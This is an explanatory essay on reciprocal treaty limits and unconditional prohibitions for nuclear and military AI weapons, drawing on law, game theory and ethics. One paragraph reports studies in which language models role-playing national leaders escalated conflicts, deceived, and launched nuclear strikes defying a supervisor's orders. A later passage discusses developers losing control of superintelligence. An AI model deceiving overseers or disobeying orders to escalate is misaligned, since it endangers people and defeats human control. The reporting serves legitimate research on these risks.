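# Reciprocal arms control and non-reciprocal norms for nuclear and AI weapons

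## What makes a weapons limit reciprocal or non-reciprocal

In arms control, states agree to limit the weapons they develop, build, keep or use. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), groups these agreements by stage in a weapon's life. Non-proliferation rules keep the underlying technology from spreading. Bans forbid states to develop, produce or stockpile a weapon, while arms-limitation treaties allow the weapon but cap its numbers. Other rules govern use in war. States may write any of these into a binding treaty or a non-binding declaration. Restraint can also come from customary law, which develops from what states do over time, or from a tacit understanding.

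A weapons limit is reciprocal if a state restrains itself on condition that the other parties do the same. It is non-reciprocal if it binds a state whether or not others, including its enemies, observe it.

New START was reciprocal, while the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is not. New START capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each until it expired in February 2026. Either government could withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests", and the whole treaty would end three months after the other side received notice. Neither state would have stayed under the cap alone. The prohibition treaty, which 122 states adopted at the United Nations in 2017, sets no numerical cap and requires no matching commitment from a rival. Each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, possess, use or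 threaten to use a nuclear weapon. Its parties are bound even though no nuclear-armed state has joined, as William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, notes in the Lieber Institute's *Nuclear Weapons Part II* (2026). The wording gives them no right to respond to a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons.

### Specific and diffuse reciprocity

In *Reciprocity in international relations* (1986), the American political scientist Robert Keohane started from the absence of a common government over states. Whatever produces cooperation between them has to be consistent with sovereignty and self-help. Reciprocity seems to qualify because it needs no central enforcer, but writers on trade, game theory and social exchange were using the word for different things. Keohane therefore distinguished two kinds. According to the paper's abstract in *International Organization*, specific reciprocity is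 the exchange of items of equivalent value between specified partners, as when one state scraps a hundred missiles because another scraps a hundred. In diffuse reciprocity, the parties define equivalence less strictly, and a state may regard its partners as a group. It behaves well towards the group over time and expects the group to behave well in return, without keeping count of its exchanges with each member.

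Keohane took the idea from the sociologist Peter Blau, who had contrasted economic exchange, where the parties specify the benefits precisely and need no trust, with social exchange, where the returns are indefinite and come later. Specific reciprocity fails when a particular partner stops reciprocating, but cooperation under diffuse reciprocity depends on "the continued successful functioning of the group", so it can survive one member's default.

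Game theorists usually study specific reciprocity through the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the players are two armed states. Each would most like to arm while the other holds back. Its second choice is for both to hold back, its third is for both to arm, and its last is to hold back alone. In a single round, each state does better by arming whatever the other does, so both arm and end up worse off than if both had held back. If the game repeats, a state can answer restraint with restraint and cheating with cheating, which gives the other side a reason to cooperate. If both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. But Keohane points out that even a little uncertainty about the other player can make reciprocity rational again.

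A non-reciprocal obligation binds a state even if it gets nothing in return. This differs from diffuse reciprocity, in which a state still expects a return. A government may accept an unconditional duty because it hopes that general good conduct will benefit it in the long run, but the duty remains even if no benefit comes.

Some wrongs are also hard to answer in kind. Keohane's example is the hijacking of a TWA airliner by Shiite militants in June 1985. Under many ethical doctrines, it would have been wrong for the United States to seize innocent Shiites as hostages in reply. When adversaries hold themselves to very different standards, one side may be unwilling to do what the other has done, which makes like-for-like exchange impossible. The unwilling side is restrained by a norm, a shared standard of proper conduct, written or unwritten, whose breach brings blame. Blau reserved the word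 for moral codes that override self-interest. Keohane used it more broadly, to include standards that even an egoist could follow. The broader use suits weapons better because governments rarely separate their interests from their scruples.

### How treaty law sorts obligations

Lawyers reached a similar distinction by asking what happens after a breach. In the 1950s Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, a British jurist, was preparing draft rules on treaties for the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law. His second report, of 1957, divided the obligations in multilateral treaties into three classes:

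- Reciprocal obligations consist of a mutual interchange of benefits, in which each party owes specific treatment to each of the others individually. Diplomatic privileges work this way. The treaty may have a hundred members, but it amounts to a bundle of two-sided deals.
- Interdependent obligations are those where performance by any party necessarily depends on an equal or corresponding performance by all the others. Fitzmaurice's example was disarmament.
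- Integral obligations bind each party independently of what the others do. Humanitarian treaties belong here, and the standard example is the Genocide Convention of 1948.

The International Court of Justice had already described integral treaties in 1951, in an opinion on the Genocide Convention. The court held that parties to such a treaty have no individual interests in it, only a common one, so the idea of a "perfect contractual balance between rights and duties" does not apply.

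According to Fitzmaurice's *Fourth report on the Law of Treaties* (1959), international law reads a condition of reciprocity into every treaty outside the integral class. If one party stops performing, the others may withhold an equivalent and corresponding performance from that party alone, for as long as the default lasts. For example, if state A withdraws a tariff concession, state B can withdraw the same one. Sometimes there is no corresponding obligation to withhold, as when A owes B money and B owes A none. B may then set aside a different obligation in reprisal, provided that the breach is established, negotiation has failed, and the response is proportionate and stops when the breach does. None of this applies to integral treaties, because each party's duty under them is "self-existent, absolute and inherent" and does not depend on what the others do. Fitzmaurice gives the example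 of social or humanitarian treaties, whose main purpose is to benefit individuals.

Disarmament needed its own class because a state cannot limit its response to the one party that broke the treaty. It can raise tariffs against one country alone, but if it rearms against one treaty partner, its new missiles can threaten all the others too. Fitzmaurice's 1957 scheme therefore let the other parties end an interdependent treaty altogether after a fundamental breach. Such a limit is still reciprocal in the ordinary sense, because each party's promise depends on the promises of the others.

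Some arms treaties are not clearly reciprocal or non-reciprocal. Boothby describes the core duties of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty as reciprocal. Nuclear-armed parties must not hand over nuclear weapons, and the other parties must not receive or make them. These duties correspond but are unequal, because one group keeps the weapons that the other gives up. It is better to classify each obligation separately than to classify the treaty as a whole.

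The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties dropped Fitzmaurice's labels but kept much of the substance. Article 60 deals with "material breach", a violation serious enough to undermine the treaty itself. If one side commits such a breach of a two-party treaty, the other may terminate or suspend the treaty. In a multilateral treaty, any party may suspend its performance if the breach "radically changes the position of every party", a condition that closely fits disarmament.

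Under Article 60(5), which Switzerland proposed, the right to terminate or suspend does not extend to provisions for the "protection of the human person" in treaties "of a humanitarian character", in particular provisions that prohibit reprisals against the people those treaties protect. A government cannot suspend its duties to prisoners of war because the enemy mistreats prisoners. A cap on warheads plainly falls outside this exception. A weapons ban with a humanitarian purpose is a less clear case, since it protects people by abolishing a device and is part of what is otherwise a disarmament treaty. The exception prevents a state from citing the other side's breach to excuse non-performance, but does not affect any right to withdraw that the treaty itself grants.

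### The rule in humanitarian law

International humanitarian law, which limits how parties fight and protects people who take no part in the fighting, contains the firmest statement of non-reciprocity in the law. An adversary's violations do not release a state from its own obligations. Article 1 of all four Geneva Conventions of 1949 requires the parties to respect them "in all circumstances". The Ukrainian Red Cross' *The Principle of Non-Reciprocity in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) cites this article alongside Rule 140 of customary humanitarian law, under which the duty to respect that law "does not depend on reciprocity".

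Earlier law was more conditional. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare applied only if every belligerent was a party, so it could stop applying to all of them if a single non-party joined the war. Under the Geneva Conventions, parties remain bound among themselves even when a non-party is fighting alongside or against them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts that reciprocity still has a role in deciding whether a treaty applies between two states, but holds that it has none in the duty to respect the treaty once it applies.

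The usual justification for a non-reciprocal limit is that the duty is owed to the people it protects rather than to the opposing party. A captured soldier or a child in an enemy city has not committed the enemy's crimes. Colombia's Constitutional Court reasoned that humanitarian guarantees belong to non-combatants, so the opposing party's misconduct cannot forfeit them. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia went further in its Kupreškić judgment and compared the rule to Kant's categorical imperative, under which people ought to fulfil their obligations whether or not others do.

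These rules already apply to new weapons. If a machine cannot distinguish a civilian from a soldier, a commander may not send it into a crowded town, even if the enemy has done so. But the rules contain no general ban on owning a weapon and no limit on how many a state may hold.

### Covenants, commitment and verification

The word "covenant" has two nearly opposite meanings. Writers sometimes use it for an unconditional promise, but for Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), it meant a mutual agreement in which at least one side has to be trusted to perform later. Hobbes thought that where neither side has yet performed and no common power stands over them, any reasonable suspicion voids the agreement, because whoever goes first has no assurance that the other will follow. This is why he wrote that covenants without the sword "are but words". He did allow that a party has reason to keep faith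 once the other has performed, so the difficulty is getting either side to go first.

In a later sense of the word, a covenant is a standing promise that does not depend on getting anything in return. "Covenant-style constraint" here means a non-reciprocal obligation that a party accepts as a lasting commitment, often in the words "never under any circumstances". The term is descriptive and is not a legal category. A court would look at the treaty's text, any reservations (statements by which a state excludes or changes the effect of a clause when it joins), and the rules on breach and withdrawal.

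Political scientists now call Hobbes's worry the commitment problem. A deal would benefit both sides, but at least one cannot credibly promise to keep it because its incentives will change. Suppose two states agree not to exploit a new weapon, and one expects to be far ahead in five years. Even if both are sincere today, the weaker state has reason to doubt that the other will keep its promise once it is ahead.

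Verification is the collection and judgement of evidence on whether parties are keeping an agreement. Inspectors may gather the evidence under a formal regime, or each state may rely on its own intelligence services. CNAS regards sufficient transparency as the key in either case, but notes that states resist it because openness that reassures a rival may also reveal where their forces are vulnerable. Better evidence can expose cheating, but it cannot guarantee that a state will want to comply in the future.

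A reciprocal limit relies heavily on verification, since each party's willingness to keep complying depends on whether it believes the others are complying. A non-reciprocal duty can bind states without verification, though they may still want it. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, for example, combines an unconditional prohibition with international inspectors.

The first difficulty in limiting AI weapons is defining what the limit would cover. Here, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Human control is the requirement that people make, or can effectively govern, decisions to use force. Its exact meaning is disputed. One government may want a person to approve every strike, while another may accept a commander setting the area, duration and type of target beforehand. Limits could be reciprocal or non-reciprocal.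 Two rivals might each agree to field no more than a fixed number of autonomous aircraft, or a state might undertake never to let a machine choose a human target, whatever its enemies do.

### A difference of degree

Few weapons limits are purely reciprocal or purely non-reciprocal. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of poison gas in war, but many states joined with reservations that released them from the ban against any enemy that used gas first, so for them it prohibited only first use. The Chemical Weapons Convention removed this exception by requiring states to undertake "never under any circumstances" to use chemical weapons and by prohibiting reservations to its articles.

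Even humanitarian law retains a small reciprocal element, the belligerent reprisal, which is an otherwise unlawful act meant to force an enemy back into compliance. Treaties prohibit reprisals against prisoners, the wounded and many civilians. But in its study of customary law, the ICRC found it difficult to conclude that custom forbids every reprisal against civilians during hostilities. It also said that any lawful reprisal must meet strict conditions, including proportionality, last resort and a decision at the highest level of government.

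A state may keep an unconditional rule for conditional reasons. CNAS maintains that during war, fear of enemy reprisal restrains militaries and international condemnation does not. This claim about behaviour could be true even of a treaty that does not mention reciprocity, so the wording of a promise is weak evidence of why governments keep it.

Withdrawal clauses blur the line most. Nearly every prohibition on a weapon has one, and so do the Geneva Conventions.

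| Treaty | Notice for leaving | If the leaving state is at war |
|---|---|---|
| New START (2010) | Three months | No delay |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three months | No delay |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Ninety days | No delay |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Six months | Exit waits until the conflict ends |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Twelve months | Exit waits until the conflict ends |
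| Geneva Conventions (1949) | One year | Exit waits for peace and the repatriation of protected people |

The mine ban and the nuclear prohibition treaty both allow withdrawal, so their phrase "never under any circumstances" binds a state only while it is a party. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states lawfully withdrew from the mine ban. The nuclear prohibition treaty lets a party withdraw on the same ground as New START, that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A state would be most tempted to leave during a war, but if it is already at war it stays bound until the fighting ends, and its departure would not release the remaining parties. By contrast, if the United States or Russia had given notice of withdrawal from New START, the other would have been free of its limits three months later.

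## The case for reciprocal, verified limits

Two states can distrust each other completely and still both gain from limiting their weapons. The American economist Thomas Schelling, in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960, reprinted 2005), applied this idea to the United States and the Soviet Union. He argued that a Soviet gain was not always an American loss, because both countries would lose a nuclear war. Both therefore had reason to reduce the advantage of striking first, prevent false alarms, keep third parties from dragging them into a war, and save money on forces that cancelled each other out.

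Schelling did not think reciprocal limits required good faith. He suspected that a pretence of trust would get in the way by obscuring each side's real reasons for keeping a bargain. He wrote that ancient despots may have understood this better. Because they hated one another, they exchanged hostages, drank wine from the same glass and even swapped spies so that each court received authentic information.

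### What the limits are for

Schelling worried most about weapons that give an advantage to whoever shoots first. If two rivals keep their bombers on open airfields, where a surprise attack could destroy them, even a government that wants peace may attack in a crisis because it expects to be attacked if it waits. The rival can reason the same way, which gives the first government more cause to hurry. Schelling called this "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Missile submarines and other forces that can survive a first strike reduce the fear on both sides, because their owner can wait out an alarm and the rival gains little by attacking.

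On this view, a good agreement might leave both sides with fewer weapons, more weapons or different ones. Reconnaissance satellites, for example, can warn a defender or supply an attacker with targets, so governments have to work out which effect will be greater before they decide whether to ban them. Schelling admitted that this made negotiation harder, because experts would disagree and a new discovery could overturn the reasoning behind a treaty within a year.

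Schelling and Morton Halperin set out the aims of arms control in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Their definition, which Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) reproduces, became the most widely used. They wrote that potential enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, reducing the costs and risks of their arms competition, and limiting the scope and violence of any war that does break out. According to *Arms Control at a Crossroads* (Larsen and Smith, 2024), most theorists and political leaders gave priority to preventing war, above all nuclear war.

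These aims can conflict. Schelling thought safer forces might cost more. He also saw merit in weapons that could devastate cities but not destroy enemy missiles, because they gave neither side a reason to strike first. Such weapons make war less likely but more destructive if it happens.

In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, the political scientist Robert Jervis writes that arms control theory rests on two claims. The first is that hostile states almost always have important military interests in common, and the second is that good arms control does not conflict with good military policy. Jervis thinks the first can hold even between bitter enemies, but he doubts that the second always holds when one side is highly aggressive. Reassurance works on a frightened rival, and mutual fear may have helped cause the war of 1914. But an aggressive rival may need to be threatened instead.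 Britain tried to conciliate Germany in the 1930s, and war still followed.

Reciprocal limits do not have to be written down. When Schelling wrote, the superpowers had gone some time without testing nuclear weapons, although they had no formal agreement or right of inspection. Each would probably have resumed if the other had. Schelling counted this as arms control because signed treaties also rely mainly on the expectation that each side will abstain only if the other does. He thought tacit limits had to be simple. Two rivals can converge on "no tests" without talking, but they are unlikely to converge on the same list of permitted yields and altitudes. *Arms Control and Arms Race* calls unilateral arms control "an oxymoron", although it accepts that one state may move first to draw a response from another.

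### Why fast detection matters

In *The Future of Arms Control* (1961), Schelling described military preparations as a nonzero-sum game, in which both players can gain or lose together. A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows how such players can keep a bargain that nobody enforces. Suppose two states each choose every year whether to arm or hold back. The illustrative numbers below give one state's payoff for the year.

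| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | −3 |
| State arms | 5 | 1 |

In any single year, a government gets a higher payoff by arming, whatever its rival does, so only the rival's later response can make restraint worthwhile. How much that response matters depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit of payoff next year. If δ is 0.8, a payoff of 10 next year is worth 8 now. Governments have a low δ if they are impatient or doubt that the relationship will last.

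Let both states follow a strict rule: hold back until the other side arms, then arm every year for good. A state that keeps the bargain receives 3 a year, which is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A state that cheats receives 5 this year. The rival then responds, and the cheater receives 1 in every later year:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Keeping the bargain is at least as good as cheating when

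3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. Dividing the immediate gain from cheating (5 − 3) by the drop in the cheater's yearly payoff once the rival responds (5 − 1) gives the same figure.

Now suppose that the rival takes k years to discover the cheating. The cheater collects 5 in each of those years and 1 in every year afterwards, which is worth

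5(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) + δᵏ/(1 − δ) = (5 − 4δᵏ)/(1 − δ).

Restraint is worthwhile only if 3 ≥ 5 − 4δᵏ. This requires δᵏ ≥ 0.5, or equivalently δ ≥ 0.5^(1/k).

| Years of undetected cheating | Lowest δ at which restraint pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

The term δᵏ is today's value of a payoff that arrives when the cheating is detected. With these numbers, a state keeps the bargain only if it values that payoff at least half as much as an immediate one. A government with a δ of 0.8 will comply if its rival would catch it within three years, since 0.8³ is about 0.51. It will cheat if detection would take four years, since 0.8⁴ is about 0.41. Better monitoring can therefore make a bargain hold even if the governments become no friendlier or more patient.

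Slow detection is more dangerous when the gain from cheating is larger. If the payoff for arming alone were 9 instead of 5, the threshold would be 0.75 with detection after one year and about 0.94 with detection after five. The formula omits the payoff of −3 because only the victim receives it. Over five years of hidden cheating, the victim would receive a total of −15, before discounting, instead of the 15 it expected. A state that fears this outcome may refuse the bargain.

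In the model, even very patient states can get stuck in an arms race, because if each expects the other to arm, neither gains by stopping alone. The strict rule also punishes a wrongly accused state as heavily as one that cheated. The model keeps payoffs fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that a cheater gains a decisive lead before anyone notices.

Schelling thought the danger from hidden missiles grew as arsenals shrank. A hidden hundred would change little if each side had a thousand missiles, but could decide a war if each had ten. He similarly argued that the American response to the first Soviet satellite in 1957 was calm because existing arms provided so much security that no single achievement seemed able to upset the balance.

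Evidence about a rival's forces can also prevent an arms race between states that are not cheating. Schelling imagined two states that each feel safe as long as the other has fewer than twice as many missiles as they do. They can stop building at a modest level if both know the true numbers, but if they have to guess, each may keep building to close a gap that does not exist.

### When limits succeed

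The game assumes that both sides want a limit and can monitor it. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an article adapted from the CNAS study, Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre used the history of arms control to work out when those conditions hold. They argue that success depends on how desirable a limit is to states and how feasible it is to keep.

The desirability of arms control depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its "perceived horribleness". A weapon may seem horrible because it causes needless suffering, harms civilians and soldiers indiscriminately, or destabilises relations between states. Military value usually matters more. Nuclear weapons cause far greater suffering than chemical weapons, yet states have largely given up chemical weapons while the nuclear powers have kept their arsenals. According to CNAS, the ban on lasers designed to blind people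 permanently was easier to accept because armies may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily.

The feasibility of a reciprocal limit depends on whether states can draw a clear line, avoid crossing it, check that others do the same, and make the limit work with only a few participants. Aerial bombing shows how a limit can fail by accident. Britain and Germany both avoided bombing each other's cities at the start of the Second World War. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in response, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and the restraint collapsed.

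Lamberth and Scharre regard reciprocity as the main reason that states comply. They cite the political scientist James Morrow, who studied the laws of war in 48 interstate wars between 1900 and 1991 and found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to matter much less. States broke binding treaties on gas in the First World War, while the non-binding Missile Technology Control Regime has had some success in restricting missile exports. Formal agreements still help each side know what the other expects.

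This framework classifies past cases better than it predicts new ones. It does not assign weights to the criteria, and horribleness depends on perceptions that CNAS itself calls "not always logical". Nobody has a good explanation for why death by poison seems worse than many other deaths in war. History also gives some support to advocates of prohibition, because complete bans have generally held up better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. The elaborate treaties between Washington and Moscow are exceptions, but they needed only two parties to agree and regulated what each side built or deployed in peacetime.

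### Which limits could work for military AI

Lamberth and Scharre look for narrow limits on military AI because they do not expect states to ban all of it. Armies can use AI for aircraft maintenance as well as for targeting, and a total ban would be about as impractical as a nineteenth-century ban on industrialisation. But governments of that period did set similarly narrow limits on particular products of industrial chemistry, including exploding bullets and poison gas.

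Limits on autonomous weapons are hard to verify because a rival cannot see software. An autonomous missile may look identical to an ordinary one, and its owner can change the code as soon as inspectors leave. Lamberth and Scharre therefore suggest that states regulate features that outsiders can observe and owners cannot easily change, such as size, weight, endurance and payload. If governments fear swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, whether autonomous or not. Several Cold War treaties likewise limited whole classes of missiles, because a rule against nuclear-armed missiles alone would have been harder to check. But these broader limits also require states to give up some weapons that nobody objected to.

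States could also agree on how autonomous machines behave near one another. Lamberth and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for uncrewed vessels, similar to the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. It could set rules for how such vessels act near other ships and how an armed one signals that it is about to escalate. Other navies could see whether a vessel obeyed, although a software update could quickly change its behavior. Lamberth and Scharre count such an agreement among the less contentious first steps, and note that existing agreements regulate how crewed ships and aircraft behave.

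Their remaining proposal is to limit computing power. Developers train the most capable AI models on thousands of specialised chips, and a few countries control key steps in making those chips. Limits could work even if some chips escaped control, because a violator would need many. But running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it, and developers or thieves can release it publicly. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed. Between 2012 and 2021, the computing power needed for a given level of performance on a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months.

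This proposal does not seem reciprocal. Lamberth and Scharre's main example is the export controls that the United States imposed in October 2022 to deny China advanced chips. The United States accepted no equivalent limit on its own military. Lamberth and Scharre also recommend constraining China's chip production and keeping Chinese firms dependent on American technology. These measures are non-proliferation imposed by one rival on another. They would become a reciprocal limit only if the United States restricted its own use of chips in return for Chinese restraint.

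### Acting before the technology settles

Several proposals from 2026 would extend arms control to AI before armies come to depend on it. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, define anticipatory arms control as seeking restraint before a technology is militarised or hard to restrict. They argue that treaties have worked for things that states can define, count and monitor, while AI may do most of its damage by changing other systems, such as nuclear command or biological research. Private laboratories also make many of the important choices before governments understand them.

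In April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies brought more than 100 experts from government, universities and the AI industry to Pacific Grove, California, to begin what it calls the Asilomar process. The organisers later published seven principles. One requires meaningful human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and another requires AI developers to help anticipate risks. A second conference is due in April 2027. So far, the principles are closer to shared norms than to a reciprocal bargain, since no state has offered to accept limits if a rival does the same. States could still use the principles as the terms of such an offer.

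The historical evidence for acting early is mixed. Lamberth and Scharre note that governments may find it easier to give up a weapon their forces do not yet rely on. But governments are poor at predicting how a technology will develop. Before the First World War they banned gas only when it was delivered by projectiles, so Germany could release chlorine from canisters at Ypres without breaking the letter of the rule. The ban on blinding lasers avoided this problem by prohibiting lasers designed to blind, whatever their technical details.

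Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that diplomats cannot solve the technical part of the problem alone. Nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts from both sides can check. No comparable test can establish in advance that an AI model will not make a catastrophic decision. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that AI researchers must take a leading role in developing such methods, together with arms control specialists.

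Advocates of reciprocal, verified limits cite experiments in which language models acted as leaders of simulated countries. Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five models and found that all of them tended to escalate conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and that most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 newer models and found cases of deception and of nuclear strikes launched in defiance of a supervisor's orders. These were role-playing exercises, so they do not show how a real command system would behave. They do suggest a problem that the repeated game leaves out, which is that two governments could sincerely promise restraint and still break the promise if they relied on machines that did not follow orders.

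Fujimoto and Benz suggest that a state may want its enemy to keep humans in charge of its weapons. The state doesn't have to trust those humans, only to consider them less dangerous than a fully autonomous system that pursues military objectives without compassion. This is the kind of common interest that Schelling described.

Their research agenda includes tamper-resistant ways to monitor computing power, ways for adversaries' AI systems to cooperate, and measures of how far humans have lost control. They would also test whether computing power predicts dangerous military capabilities closely enough to base limits on it, which nobody has yet established. They concede it may be too early for formal AI arms control. Governments could start with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without setting caps.

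*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) calls on the major nuclear powers to commit, ideally in a binding agreement, to keeping effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. It also proposes talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation, alongside verifiable caps on arsenals. The caps fit the Cold War model well, but the promise of human control fits it badly because, as Lamberth and Scharre point out, an adversary probably could not observe restrictions on AI in nuclear command, so cheating could stay hidden for a long time. Kimball would address this by requiring independent audits and regular reports from military officials.

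The most ambitious argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at almost every mental task. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. They argue that a race would then be extremely dangerous even for the leader. A frightened rival might attack the project, the developers might lose control of the system, or the few people who controlled it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

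If so, the race is what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each state would rather hold back as long as the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. Mutual restraint is already each side's first choice, so verification only has to give each side enough confidence in the other, rather than outweigh a temptation to cheat.

In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If American leaders regard both outcomes as equally disastrous, they will build it. On the same assumptions, a verified agreement would make holding back the safer choice only if it brought the 20% below 10%. But this conclusion depends on both governments believing that a race is so dangerous. A government that expects to win safely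 still faces a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which it does better by building whatever the other side does.

### The objection from disarmament

Advocates of prohibition object that a cap on a weapon also gives permission to own it. New START, for example, allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Schelling's own reasoning partly supports this objection. He acknowledged that measures against surprise attack were "designed to preserve a nuclear striking power", and he compared two retaliatory forces to an exchange of hostages, with the civilians of both countries as the hostages. Anyone who thinks it wrong to threaten a city with destruction will not be satisfied by an agreement that makes the threat more stable.

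A conditional promise also gives great influence to whichever party wants restraint least. The first Trump administration tried but failed to bring China into talks on a successor to New START, according to Larsen and Smith. Consensus diplomacy has a similar weakness. Shaw and colleagues report that negotiators at the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty removed all mention of AI from the draft text, but the conference still failed to agree on a final document.

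In reply, Schelling granted that stabilised deterrence was "a poor second best" to a peaceful, disarmed world. But he argued that governments could not choose that world, and that measures to reduce the risk of war were attractive when the alternative was a greater risk. He also questioned whether disarmament would last. States that had scrapped their weapons could build them again, and a race that started from almost nothing might be especially violent because a small lead would matter so much. He suggested that people wise enough to disarm and stay disarmed may also be wise enough to keep weapons without using them.

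This exchange stems from a disagreement about what causes wars. People who believe that weapons themselves lead to war want to eliminate them, while Schelling blamed particular features of weapons and wanted to change those. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes a similar split over whether the United States should attack North Korea's nuclear forces, seek a stable relationship with it as a new nuclear power, or renew efforts to abolish nuclear weapons everywhere.

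Larsen and Smith add a practical argument for limits among the states that have the weapons. Proposals for complete disarmament in the 1950s did not stop the arms race, and policymakers turned to partial measures as more realistic. Larsen and Smith judge that the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons have had limited effects because they lack the full support of the great powers. Lamberth and Scharre, however, count the landmine and cluster-munition bans among the successes. The practical argument is stronger for nuclear weapons, because a treaty between Washington and Moscow can reduce the danger from the largest arsenals without waiting for every state to agree on abolition.

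It is harder to show that the limits themselves made the world safer. Jervis attributes the rapid progress in arms control at the end of the Cold War mainly to political change inside the Soviet Union, and less to clever proposals or new technology. If he is right, rivals reach their best agreements after they have become less hostile and need such agreements less. Schelling himself later complained that negotiators had argued over the number of weapons and neglected accuracy, readiness and speed of delivery, which make a first strike tempting.

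The practical argument is also stronger for some AI systems than for others. Only a few countries control the chips needed to train the most advanced models, so an agreement among them could cover much of the danger. But many states could build small armed drones, and an agreement between two of them would leave all the others free to build them.

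## The case for prohibitions that bind whatever others do

Supporters of non-reciprocal prohibitions think states should keep some limits even when their rivals break them. Some of their arguments are moral and would hold even if a country lost its independence through restraint. Others are predictions about how governments behave, which evidence could refute. Someone can accept either kind of argument without accepting the other.

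### Threatening the innocent

In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987), the Catholic philosophers John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez argued on moral grounds that the West should give up nuclear deterrence even if the Soviet Union kept its weapons. Grisez had published a shorter version of the argument, which Boyle helped to refine, in *The Moral Implications of a Nuclear Deterrent* (1982).

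The argument begins with the rule that choosing to kill innocent people is always wrong. Anyone who has taken no part in fighting or violent crime counts as innocent, whatever their moral character, and that includes most people in any city.

Grisez then argues that a conditional intention to kill is as wrong as an unconditional one. He compares a government that relies on deterrence to a terrorist who will set off a bomb unless he gets what he wants. The terrorist hopes nobody will die, but he is already willing to commit murder. A government that threatens to destroy enemy cities also hopes it will never have to, and in Grisez's view it has the same murderous will.

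Defenders of deterrence replied that the United States did not target civilians "as such". Grisez answered that the deaths of millions of civilians were part of the harm that made the threat work, so it did not matter where the missiles pointed. Others suggested that a president could bluff. According to a review of the 1987 book in The New York Review of Books, the three philosophers rejected this because deterrence depends on many people, including the crews of missile submarines, who must really be willing to fire even if the president has privately resolved never to.

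Grisez did not think the Soviet threat to American cities excused the American threat to Soviet ones. The people who would die in Moscow had not made the Soviet threat, and he suspected that they had less say over their leaders than Americans had over theirs. He also rejected the common compromise of keeping the deterrent until both sides disarmed. He argued that a government may sometimes tolerate other people's wrongdoing, but it cannot merely tolerate its own, because it is choosing to do wrong. If the threat is murderous, the government has to withdraw it whatever its rival does.

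None of the three claimed this would be safe. They expected the Soviet Union to use its nuclear monopoly to extract concessions. At best the West would have to defer to Moscow as Finland did, and at worst it would share the fate of Poland or Czechoslovakia. They thought the West should accept that risk and defend itself by other means, including lethal force.

The political philosopher Michael Walzer agreed that killing civilians is wrong, but allowed it in an extreme emergency, when a regime like Nazi Germany threatens to destroy a free civilisation. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez replied that this exception relies on consequentialism, the view that only results make an act right or wrong. They thought that view was false even in emergencies.

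Gregory Kavka raised a different difficulty in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), which is that an intention to retaliate wrongly might prevent a terrible crime without harming anyone. Jeff McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, believes there are strong moral arguments against deterrence, but he does not count the argument from wrongful intention among them. These objections weaken the inference from the wrongness of killing to the wrongness of threatening to kill, but they do not affect the prohibition on killing itself, which is what matters once an enemy has attacked.

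In *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, the political scientist Scott Sagan wants the United States to declare that it will never deliberately attack civilians, even in reprisal for an attack on American civilians. He notes that when North Vietnam tortured American prisoners, few people argued that Americans could torture North Vietnamese prisoners in return. But Sagan opposes unilateral disarmament. He would have the United States threaten an enemy's forces and leaders, and use nuclear weapons only against targets that conventional weapons could not destroy.

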